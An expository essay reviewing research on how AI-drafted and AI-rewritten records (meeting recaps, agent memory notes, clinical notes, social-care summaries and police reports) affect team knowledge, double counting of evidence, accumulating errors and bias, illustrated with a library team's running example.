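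The change in the proposals also makes the directory harder to maintain. People learn who knows what partly by reading each other's work, and a technical proposal used to be fairly good evidence that its author understood the technology. Many of the AI users at Procter & Gamble submitted text in which over three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. A colleague who reads such a proposal can't tell whether the marketing specialist who submitted it could answer a follow-up question about materials.

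When people consult each other, they also learn about each other's knowledge and work. If Tomasz asks Paul about the entrance, Tomasz learns that Paul knows about entrances, and Paul learns that the children's sessions need one. Neither of them learns this if Tomasz asks the AI instead. The Procter & Gamble experiment couldn't measure what a team loses when its members stop asking each other questions for a year, because its participants were mostly strangers who worked together for one day.

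### Entries without an author

In the studies described so far, everyone knew which contributions came from an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied groups in which people didn't know this. They put 905 people into three-person text chats for ten minutes to rank survival equipment, discuss an ethical dilemma or invent a film plot. In many groups, one or two members were AI systems. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and participants didn't learn that AI might be present until the end, when they had to say whether each teammate was human.

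People correctly identified 30.8 percent of the AI teammates and mistook 27.6 percent of the human ones for AI. If a chat contained equal numbers of each, a guess of "AI" would be right only 53 percent of the time (30.8 ÷ 58.4), little better than chance. The participants were not watching for AI while they chatted, so forewarned colleagues might do better, although the trained readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues knew to look for AI and did no better than chance.

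The AI teammates still affected the groups. Yan and colleagues had instructed some to be supportive and others to be contrarian. In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI made people feel less safe speaking up, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and lowered the quality of the discussion. A supportive AI raised the quality. These effects remained when the researchers accounted for how well people had spotted the AI. However, people who had discussed the survival equipment with a contrarian AI improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups.

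Yan and colleagues' results suggest how an unmarked AI entry could damage a directory, though their study did not test what people learned about each other's expertise. A directory links each subject to a person. Suppose the AI system adds "The annexe passed its wiring inspection" to the library's minutes without marking the sentence as its own. Tomasz assumes it came from Paul, who looks after the buildings, so his directory now wrongly links the inspection to Paul.

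Several things can then go wrong. Tomasz trusts Paul on wiring, so he is less likely to check the sentence than if he knew an AI had written it. If he does ask, Paul may say that he also read it in the minutes and assumed Ruth had found out. If the sentence turns out to be false, Tomasz may trust Paul less for a mistake Paul didn't make. And if the AI had only reworded an offhand remark by Ines, Tomasz may believe that Ines and Paul confirmed the inspection independently, although her remark was the only source.

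Mistaking a person for an AI matters too. More than a quarter of the human teammates in the experiment were mistaken for AI. If Ines writes a careful note about the network plans in tidy paragraphs, a reader who suspects AI may discount the best evidence in the folder. Labelling the AI's text helps only if readers can rely on all of it being labelled. Otherwise they will keep guessing who wrote the unlabelled text.

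An unmarked contrarian could also make it harder for the team to learn who knows what. Someone who feels unsafe in a discussion is less likely to say "I've only seen the plans", and colleagues learn how much each of them knows from remarks like that.

### The same understanding, and the right one

A team also needs some shared understanding. If everyone reads the same AI-written account of a meeting, their mental models of the task should become more alike. It is hard to find an experiment that has tested this by measuring how closely members' models match each other and the facts. The nearest evidence is indirect. In the press-release experiment, what the two members of a pair said was more alike when both had the chatbot than when only one did. At Procter & Gamble, AI made the proposals of two professions more alike. Neither study tested whether people understood the task in the same way.

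Team members can use the same AI product and still lack a shared understanding of their work. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a research paper with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Members mostly worked in separate AI conversations that their teammates couldn't see. One team received a summary of its hypothesis that Claude had drafted for one member. It was full of unexplained acronyms, and the others struggled to follow it. A participant wrote that AI was a multiplier for personal work but not for teamwork.

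The teams also had trouble keeping up with the amount of text. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI but noted what the team did with the output in only six. Teams accepted the output in one of these and modified it in five. In the other 27, members may have decided privately or not at all, or the observers may have been too busy to write the decision down. Two teams said they had kept going instead of checking quality. When asked what they would change, the teams wanted to share their sessions and work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

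The sprint had no comparison group without AI, and four people with 100 minutes to write a paper might lose track of each other anyway. It is therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the trouble. It does show how a team can have plenty of AI-written text but little common understanding, because each member has read different text.

Writing one document from a joint conversation avoids that problem, though it may create others. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues (2026) with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Pairs who talked through a task and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and were less likely to produce a document at all. Session times, uneven dropout and a grading method sensitive to length could explain some of this. The scores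 also measure only the documents, so the pairs may still have understood each other well.

Even when everyone reads the same account, agreement is easier to achieve than accuracy. Suppose that before reading the recap, Ruth thinks the annexe has no network connection, Paul thinks it has one and Tomasz has no idea. After reading it, all three think it has one. The number who are right has risen from one to three if the connection exists, and fallen from one to none if it doesn't. A researcher who measured only how similar their mental models were would record the same improvement in both cases.

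The recap may also align only part of their understanding. If it lists facts about the buildings but leaves out names, all three get the same information about the task but can still disagree about who is arranging the electrician. In the flight-simulation study by Mathieu and colleagues, partners who understood the task and each other in similar ways tended to work together better, so a record of the facts alone probably covers only part of what a team needs.

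Ruth and Paul disagreed about the network until they read the recap, and their disagreement might have led one of them to look at the plans. Now that they agree, neither has a reason to look.

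## What happens when the record is rewritten and reused many times?

By June, the library's folder contains the March recap, the April minutes and a council briefing that an AI system wrote from the other two. All three include the line about the annexe's network connection, and nobody has looked at the plans since Ines did. Errors that do little harm after one round of writing and reading can grow over several. Readers may count Ines's remark as three pieces of evidence, and each time a model rewrites it, the text may move further from what she said. A slight preference for one building may also grow as it passes back and forth between the team and the AI system.

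### One remark, three reports

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose Ruth starts with even odds that the annexe has a network connection, and that Ines is three times as likely to make her remark if it has one than if it doesn't. After Ruth hears the remark, the odds become 3 to 1, so she should be 75 percent sure.

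| Reports that Ruth counts as independent | Odds | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ines's remark | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The remark and the recap | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The remark, the recap and the briefing | 27 to 1 | 96% |

Only the second row is right. Once Ines has made the remark, the recap will probably repeat it whether or not the annexe has a connection. The recap and the briefing therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so Ruth should stay at 75 percent.

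The difference can determine whether anyone checks. Suppose a missing connection would cost the team £8,000, and a £600 visit from an electrician would reveal the problem in time. If the connection is 75 percent likely to be there, the visit avoids £2,000 in losses on average, well above its fee. At odds of 27 to 1, the visit seems to avoid only about £290, so Ruth cancels it.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates double counting with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. His mistake is obvious because the copies are identical, but Ruth's is harder to see because an AI system reworded the line for the briefing.

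Ruth also heard Ines speak in March, so the recap overlaps with what she already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats her own information and an AI system's as independent when they overlap. The overlap reduces her accuracy because the AI has less to add and because she counts the shared information twice. Neither problem arises if the two sources have nothing in common, but somebody in the room has already heard almost everything in a recap.

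People double-count information even when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one task, four computers produced the independent estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw those four numbers, while others saw the 12 and its average with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group could recover the originals (twice 10.5, minus 12, is 9), but anyone who just averaged the four numbers they saw got 9.88, because that gave the 12 too much weight.

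The study's appendix reports a median score of 0.68 for participants who saw overlapping messages, on a scale from 0 (correct use of the messages) to 1 (taking them at face value). Most people were close to one end or the other, and higher pay hardly helped. But the median fell to 0 when there were only two messages to combine. Most people also got the four-message task right after working on both versions, which drew their attention to the overlap. They could evidently do the arithmetic once they noticed they needed to. Readers of the library's briefing are worse off than the participants, because nobody has given them a diagram of which document copied from which.

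### Repetition inside a group

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled a group in which everyone makes this mistake. Members exchange opinions repeatedly without allowing for the repetition, so a member's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the model with 36 groups of four students in Barcelona. Each student received a private clue to an unknown number, and all the clues were equally reliable. For 16 rounds, the students sent their latest estimates along fixed links, which everyone could see on a diagram. In 20 groups, each person heard from two others and reported to the same two, and the four clues ended up with roughly equal weight. In the other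 16 groups, the links were uneven:

| Whose clue | Who received that member's estimates | Ideal weight | Weight in the model | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | All three others | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| Member 2 | Member 3 | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Member 3 | Members 2 and 4 | 25% | 19% | 22% |
| Member 4 | Members 1 and 3 | 25% | 36% | 34% |

Member 4 had as many listeners as member 3 but much more influence, because member 1 listened to member 4 and passed the estimate on to everybody.

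With only 16 groups, the remarkably close match with the model may be partly luck. In an earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2012), people who listened to many others also gained influence, which this model does not predict. But when Brandts and colleagues reran that experiment's uneven network with 19 new groups, the results again fitted the simpler model better.

This is good evidence that real groups double-count, but the students exchanged numbers and had no written record or AI. A team's shared recap is in member 1's position because it reaches everyone. If the same rule holds for text, a remark that gets into the recap will count for much more than an equally good one that doesn't.

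False confidence can also build up from one person to the next. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of formal models, describes people who decide in turn after seeing what others chose. If they overlook how much their predecessors copied, they mistake a growing majority for more independent evidence and become increasingly confident that the majority is right. In June, a newcomer to the library team could make the same mistake after reading in the April minutes that Ruth, Tomasz and Paul all agreed about the network.

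### Notes that get worse with revision

The calculation for Ruth was based on the line staying the same, but an AI system can also change the line each time it rewrites the record. This matters most for persistent memory, which some systems revise after every task.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write notes on how to solve problems and then use the notes on later ones. The tasks included simulated household chores, online shopping and visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. The most striking test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. The model revised its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 percent of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved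 every one.

The fall from 100 to 53 percent probably overstates the damage, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model happened to solve the first time. They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times. On this set, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without notes, 55.1 percent after one pass of note-taking and 38.5 percent after ten. This 20-point loss is smaller but still large, given that the notes were supposed to help.

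To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| It could rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| It could only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It could only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| It wrote no notes and kept the original records of its work | 76.6% |

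Rewriting old notes and reading them before adding new ones seem about equally harmful, though Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Scores rose by about 21 points when the model could delete notes but not rewrite them, and by 20 when a model that could only add notes couldn't see the old ones. A model that reads a flawed note before writing the next one tends to build on the flaw. The original records did best, since even the first summary had lost something useful.

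Some notes lost the conditions under which they applied. In the household tasks, lessons from tasks where the agent only had to move an object interfered with tasks where it had to clean the object first. In the library's record, "The annexe suits the new computers if the school shares its connection" could similarly become "The annexe suits the new computers", and a later update would then start from this as an established fact.

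More capable models showed a similar pattern when they had full control of their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without notes, peaked at 80 with them, and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still better than without notes. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the peak is the highest of many scores and includes some luck.

Rewritten notes can help even when the original records help more. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time with no memory, 58 to 85 percent with four kinds of rewritten lessons, and 90 percent with all the original records. But these lessons are about how to do a task, while a decision log mostly contains facts and reasons, which may survive rewriting better or worse than such lessons do.

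### Documents that change as they are edited

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage to ordinary documents with pairs of opposite instructions. A model might split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference was introduced by the model. The researchers put 19 models through ten such pairs on real documents from 52 fields.

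After these 20 edits, the documents had lost half their content on average, or a quarter with the three best models. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 97 percent after the first pair of edits and 81 percent after the tenth pair. If it had lost the same share each time, it would have fallen to 72 percent, so the damage slowed, but a test of only two edits would still have greatly understated the damage after twenty. A team should not expect to lose a quarter of its record this way, because reorganising a whole ledger is harder than adding a paragraph to some minutes, and stronger models have come out since. But if an AI system regenerates the entire decision log whenever somebody adds a decision, it could damage any of the old entries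 each time.

### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an AI version of the game of telephone. They passed texts through chains of 100 relays, all run by Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each relay received only the previous one's message and had to pass on its important parts to the next.

One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three public libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss occurred within the first 20 relays. The city's name always survived, but hedges and quotations typically disappeared within one to three relays. On four factual questions, people who read the original gave correct answers 81 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people who read the final version. Only 1 percent of those who read the final version could name the councillor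 who had voted against the plan and warned that it would go over budget.

Offices don't send their minutes through 100 models, but the early losses suggest that a handful might be enough to do harm. The instruction also invited each model to leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) shows that such wording can make a large difference. AI agents in an earlier study passed messages on accurately when told to be as accurate as possible, but the paper found that this accuracy disappeared without that instruction. Telling models to keep existing entries word for word might therefore prevent much of the drift.

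Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absurdly certain. On a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and nearly all ended close to 4.4. The variation between them fell by 98.5 percent, so someone reading the final versions could hardly tell which had started as guesses and which as firm conclusions.

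In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models paraphrased their own output up to five times. Changes towards greater certainty accumulated, but changes towards less certainty stayed about as common as after the first paraphrase. The two studies had different results for overconfident text, but in both, tentative text like Ines's became firmer.

Readers rated the relayed sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. The scores out of 7 were 4.4 against 3.8 when the original was tentative, and 4.3 against 3.4 when it was assertive. However, the originals were deliberately extreme, so almost any sensible rewriting might have made them more believable. Readers did notice that the relayed version of the library story lacked information.

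All this evidence of drift comes from models rewriting text without human involvement. Human readers appeared only at the end of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, and each read alone. In a real team, Ines might come back from holiday and correct the line, but these experiments had no one who could correct the text as it was passed along.

### A bias that comes back larger

People also influence the AI systems that influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed one small bias from people to an AI system and back. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

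The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it called 65 percent of new sets sad. Finally, 50 new people judged sets of faces. After each judgement, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Once they were working with the classifier, an average of 56.3 percent of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias and were not just copying its answers.

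The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on almost entirely correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad, because the bias was the only pattern it could learn.

A chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. People who saw the first group's answers were not detectably more biased than that group, and the people who then saw this second group's answers did not change. Part of the difference came from the label, because participants who believed that the classifier's answers came from another person reached only 55.3 percent in the last block. Labelling a note "written by AI" may therefore make some readers more trusting rather than more careful.

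The same process can improve judgement if the AI is right. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while one that always overstated the answer made their estimates more biased. People thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the effects were equally large. Glickman and Sharot repeated the dot results with new participants. They also repeated another experiment, in which AI-generated pictures of financial managers, mostly white men, made people more likely to pick white men for the job.

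The face experiment stopped after one round, without training a second classifier on the newly biased answers, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is a prediction about later rounds. They also say they do not know how long the bias lasts. Dohnány and colleagues propose a related loop in which chatbots and vulnerable users strengthen each other's beliefs, but this is a theory about individuals' mental health and does not test the face results.

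A recap works differently from the classifier because the AI system usually reads a team's documents without being retrained on them. A preference could still reinforce itself through the text. Ruth might mention that she leans towards the bank. If the recap then lists the bank's advantages first, her colleagues may warm to it, and the next recap may describe the team as favouring the bank. Experiments support separate parts of this loop. In the study by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list of diagnoses often repeated the doctor's when the doctor went first, and Shu and colleagues found that the framing of accurate text can shift readers' opinions. Neither study followed a team through the whole loop, so we can only guess whether a preference would keep growing, level off or meet an objection from Paul.

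### Similar text and similar ideas

If everyone reads the same AI-written text, the members' ideas may also become more alike. Repeated rewriting does narrow what the text covers. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's sources set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 relays, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, as measured by keywords, and the share that acknowledged any trade-off had fallen from 100 to 59 percent.

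The readers' own views changed less than the text did. Those who read the relayed version found it less fair to the different perspectives (4.9 out of 7, against 5.9 for the original), but they were no more likely to think that the issue had one correct answer. In a similar test about a controversial speaker at a university, average support for hosting the speaker was nearly the same among readers of either version. These results are averages, which can stay the same while individual opinions move closer together. Researchers would have to compare the spread of opinions to test for convergence.

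The best evidence from real groups is the Habermas Machine experiment. Members' opinions converged whether they preferred the AI's statement or a human mediator's, so the convergence may have little to do with AI. Each discussion was also short, and no group returned weeks later to make a decision based on its earlier statement.

Convergence makes double counting harder to avoid. If Ruth, Tomasz and Paul had each inspected the annexe separately, and each inspection were as informative as Ines's remark, their agreement would justify odds of 27 to 1. If all three rely on the recap, their agreement justifies only 3 to 1. A new colleague who asks each of them about the network would hear the same three answers in both cases, and would have to ask how they know in order to tell the cases apart.

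## What has happened with AI-written records in hospitals, social care and policing?

A new colleague at the library can ask Ruth, Tomasz and Paul how they know about the network, but a doctor on a night shift usually can't question the people who wrote a patient's notes, because they have gone home. Social workers who take over a case and prosecutors who read a police report are in much the same position. All of them depend heavily on the wording of the record, and AI systems now draft some of that wording.

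### Loaded words and copied text

Notes written entirely by people can already bias the next reader. Goddu and colleagues (2018) gave medical students and doctors in training a written case about a patient with sickle cell disease, a blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. According to *Words Matter*, a training workshop for health staff, participants were randomly assigned a version with or without biased language. Those who read the biased version thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. The workshop describes a similar pattern among mental health professionals, who were more likely to judge a person's character and recommend punitive measures when they read about a "substance abuser" rather than a "substance user".

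The patients were fictional, and each reader had only the text. A doctor who sees somebody in obvious pain might overcome a bad first impression. But many decisions, such as whom to see first, come before anyone meets the patient.

Estimates of how often notes contain stigmatizing language vary widely. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found it in 1 of 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than about white ones. A larger study cited in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) put the share at 43 to 59 percent, depending on the type of note. The lower figure is based on a short list of well-documented words, which according to the paper probably misses a good deal, so much of the gap may come from different definitions.

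A loaded word can also spread, because clinicians copy a lot of text. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes containing 33 billion words and found that 50.1 percent of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of this duplication came from the writer's own notes and half from other people's, so roughly a quarter of all the words duplicated somebody else's notes.

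Copying can be appropriate, since an allergy should appear in every note where it matters. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that clinicians copy text to cope with the record system. But a reader who finds "drug-seeking" in notes by three doctors may think that all three reached that opinion, when two only pasted it.

AI drafting could reduce this problem. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), a study of a network of emergency departments, found less copied text in notes written with AI help. The software drafts from what people say during the visit, so doctors have less reason to start from an old note. The study did not check whether the new text was accurate.

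### What AI scribes save

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. The best evidence of its benefits concerns doctors' workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) describes a trial by Lukac and colleagues that randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with either scribe reported a significantly lower workload.

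AI scribes may also reduce burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems and found that the share of clinic staff with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and after only a month, some of the change could be due to the tool's novelty. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (2026) reports that randomised trials have also found reductions in burnout or exhaustion, which makes the result more credible.

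The time savings are less certain, and they tend to be smaller in stricter tests:

| Setting | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Simulated primary-care visits | 69% of documentation time |
| One cardiology clinic's first evaluation of its own scribe | About 30% of documentation time per visit |
| Randomised trial at an academic centre | About 9.5% of the time spent on notes |

The first figure comes from *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026). Documentation took up 36.3 percent of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one, but the visits did not become detectably shorter. The second figure comes from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, and the third from the 2026 review of burnout. The 2026 analysis of workload pooled the studies of documentation time and estimated that scribes saved time, but the margin of error ranged from a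 large saving to a moderate loss.

Apart from any time saved, the cardiologists noticed that they made more eye contact and listened better as soon as they no longer had to type. A doctor who listens better may learn more from the patient, which would improve the record as well as the visit.

### What they get wrong

*For the record* (2026), a review of research on voice software in health care, reports that AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them. It also warns that omissions and invented details can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) tested six scribes for primary care. Every note was rated good or excellent, but all six products left something out at least once.

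Some errors are easy to spot. The cardiologists, who work in Dutch, found that their scribe had turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun".

In another, more worrying example of theirs, a patient described a history of cancer and the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The cardiologists caught it. If they hadn't, the patient's family doctor would have read a plausible sentence in a specialist's signed letter, and might well have assumed that the cardiologist had discussed the matter with the cancer team.

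Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often doctors catch errors in replies to patients' messages, which AI systems also draft. Their simulation, as summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

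The study is small, and it doesn't show how many errors the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves. They might also have been more careful with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, so a doctor who became suspicious after finding one had a good chance of finding another. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors may check less closely.

A doctor can edit an AI-drafted reply without checking the facts, for example by making it shorter and friendlier but missing a wrong dose. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that in real-world trials, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Time savings were inconsistent across these trials, and one New York University study, covered in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*,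 found a saving of about 20 seconds a message.

### From the note to the next decision

Studies that follow a scribe's note to a later clinician's decision are hard to find. The emergency-department study did not look at decisions, and *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 review, lists clinical outcomes among the major areas researchers have not examined. Some experts have predicted effects on decisions. *AI Scribes*, a 2026 commentary, argues that writing a note is part of how a doctor works out what is wrong, so leaving the writing to AI may change how doctors think.

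The commentary also cites a study of AI-drafted assessments of patients before an anaesthetic. Experts rated most drafts positively but judged that about 1 in 6 would harm clinical decisions. The experts made this prediction from reading the drafts, and nobody observed the decisions.

The closest trial is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of specialists who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups' notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

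The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the AI's text. It is reassuring, but if PreA's assessments were mostly right, specialists who copied them would write much the same notes as specialists who worked alone. A stronger test would count how many of PreA's errors appeared in the specialists' diagnoses.

### Social workers' case notes

AI transcription is already common in British social care. The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use it there, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that commented on the study, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

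Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* lists the benefits the social workers saw: less time on administration, better relationships with the people in their care and a better balance between work and home. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, provided somebody reviews the output properly.

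The errors can be serious. CARE mentions official records that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. A social worker who takes over such a file may treat the person as in danger, and would have to find the original author or recording to discover the mistake.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write, but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and what they think human oversight involves. Two files signed in the same way may therefore have been checked to very different degrees. Its interviews with 39 people cannot show how often errors get through or how much time the tools save.

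### The same needs, described differently

A summary can also be true and still make someone's needs look smaller. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real case notes on 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman used an AI model to make a second version of each note with only the person's gender changed, then had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. By this test, a fair model would produce the same summary for Mr Smith as for Mrs Smith.

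Meta's Llama 3 passed the test and Google's Gemma failed it. Both models are from 2024. The table shows the number of words on each theme in their summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

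Gemma's totals differ by only 5 to 10 percent, but some individual pairs of summaries differ strikingly. One summary described a man who went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". In the version about a woman, these became "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man of 84 with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The version about a woman described her as independent "despite her limitations".

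Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone than its summaries of women. In social care this probably favours men, because councils allocate help according to need and a bleaker summary makes a person's need look greater. Rickman did not test whether care workers would respond this way, and an in-person assessment should correct some first impressions.

Checking summaries for false statements would have missed the problem. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had invented one, so the differences come mainly from what Gemma left out. A social worker who reads only Mrs Smith's summary has no matching summary for Mr Smith to compare it with. Gemma and Llama 3 are both small and old by now, and Llama 3's result shows that the bias is not inevitable, so a council would need to run this kind of test on whichever model it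 uses.

### Police reports and the missing minutes

Several companies sell software that drafts police reports. The best-studied product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. The US Justice Department's COPS Office says Draft One works from the camera's audio and cannot interpret the video, so departments encourage officers to describe aloud what they see. Other products draft reports from an interview with the officer or from typed facts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

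Early claims of time savings were large. A police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that writing time had fallen by 82 percent. KQED reported that the department's own averages were 8 minutes with the AI software Draft One and 23 without, a fall of 65 percent. Neither figure comes from a randomised comparison, and officers may have used the software mostly for simple incidents.

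Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, ran a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports and found no significant effect on writing time. The trial could have missed a small saving, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 82 percent. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it had not saved time overall. Their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts used up time the software had saved, according to the digital rights group EFF.

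Officers' impressions were more positive. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers after a trial in one department, and 48 percent of those who had used the AI tool said it saved them time. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the time savings that social workers describe in interviews. Supervisors in the same survey thought the reports had become better and more complete.

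Whether AI-assisted police reports are better depends on the criteria reviewers use. Axon says it had 24 outside experts rate reports without knowing which ones involved AI. The AI-assisted reports did as well as the others or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but the experts were not asked to rate accuracy.

A later independent study did measure accuracy. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes these tools, reports that 92 senior officers rated a set of 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, and their ratings showed no reliable improvement in overall quality. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The officers were judging how accurate the reports seemed, not counting errors.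 Accuracy was also one of five measures, so the result (p = 0.038) could be due to chance. Even so, the study does not support the idea that fuller reports are more accurate.

### The officer's memory

Writing a police report also prepares the officer to testify, sometimes a year or more later. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Ian Adams, a former police officer who led the trial, argued that people remember what they write better than what they review. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said the worst outcome would be an officer telling the court, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it".

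The argument is plausible, but neither man cited a test with police officers. The closest evidence is the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which errors in an AI-generated police report damaged readers' memory of an incident. In their paper, they called the two safeguards, checking for errors and watching the footage, largely effective, but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection partial.

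Footage does not fully correct the effect of a false report, and this was also true of reports written by people. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, showed people body-camera footage, an officer's misleading report, or both. The false report misled people even when the footage did not support it, according to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, and it influenced those who identified with the police more.

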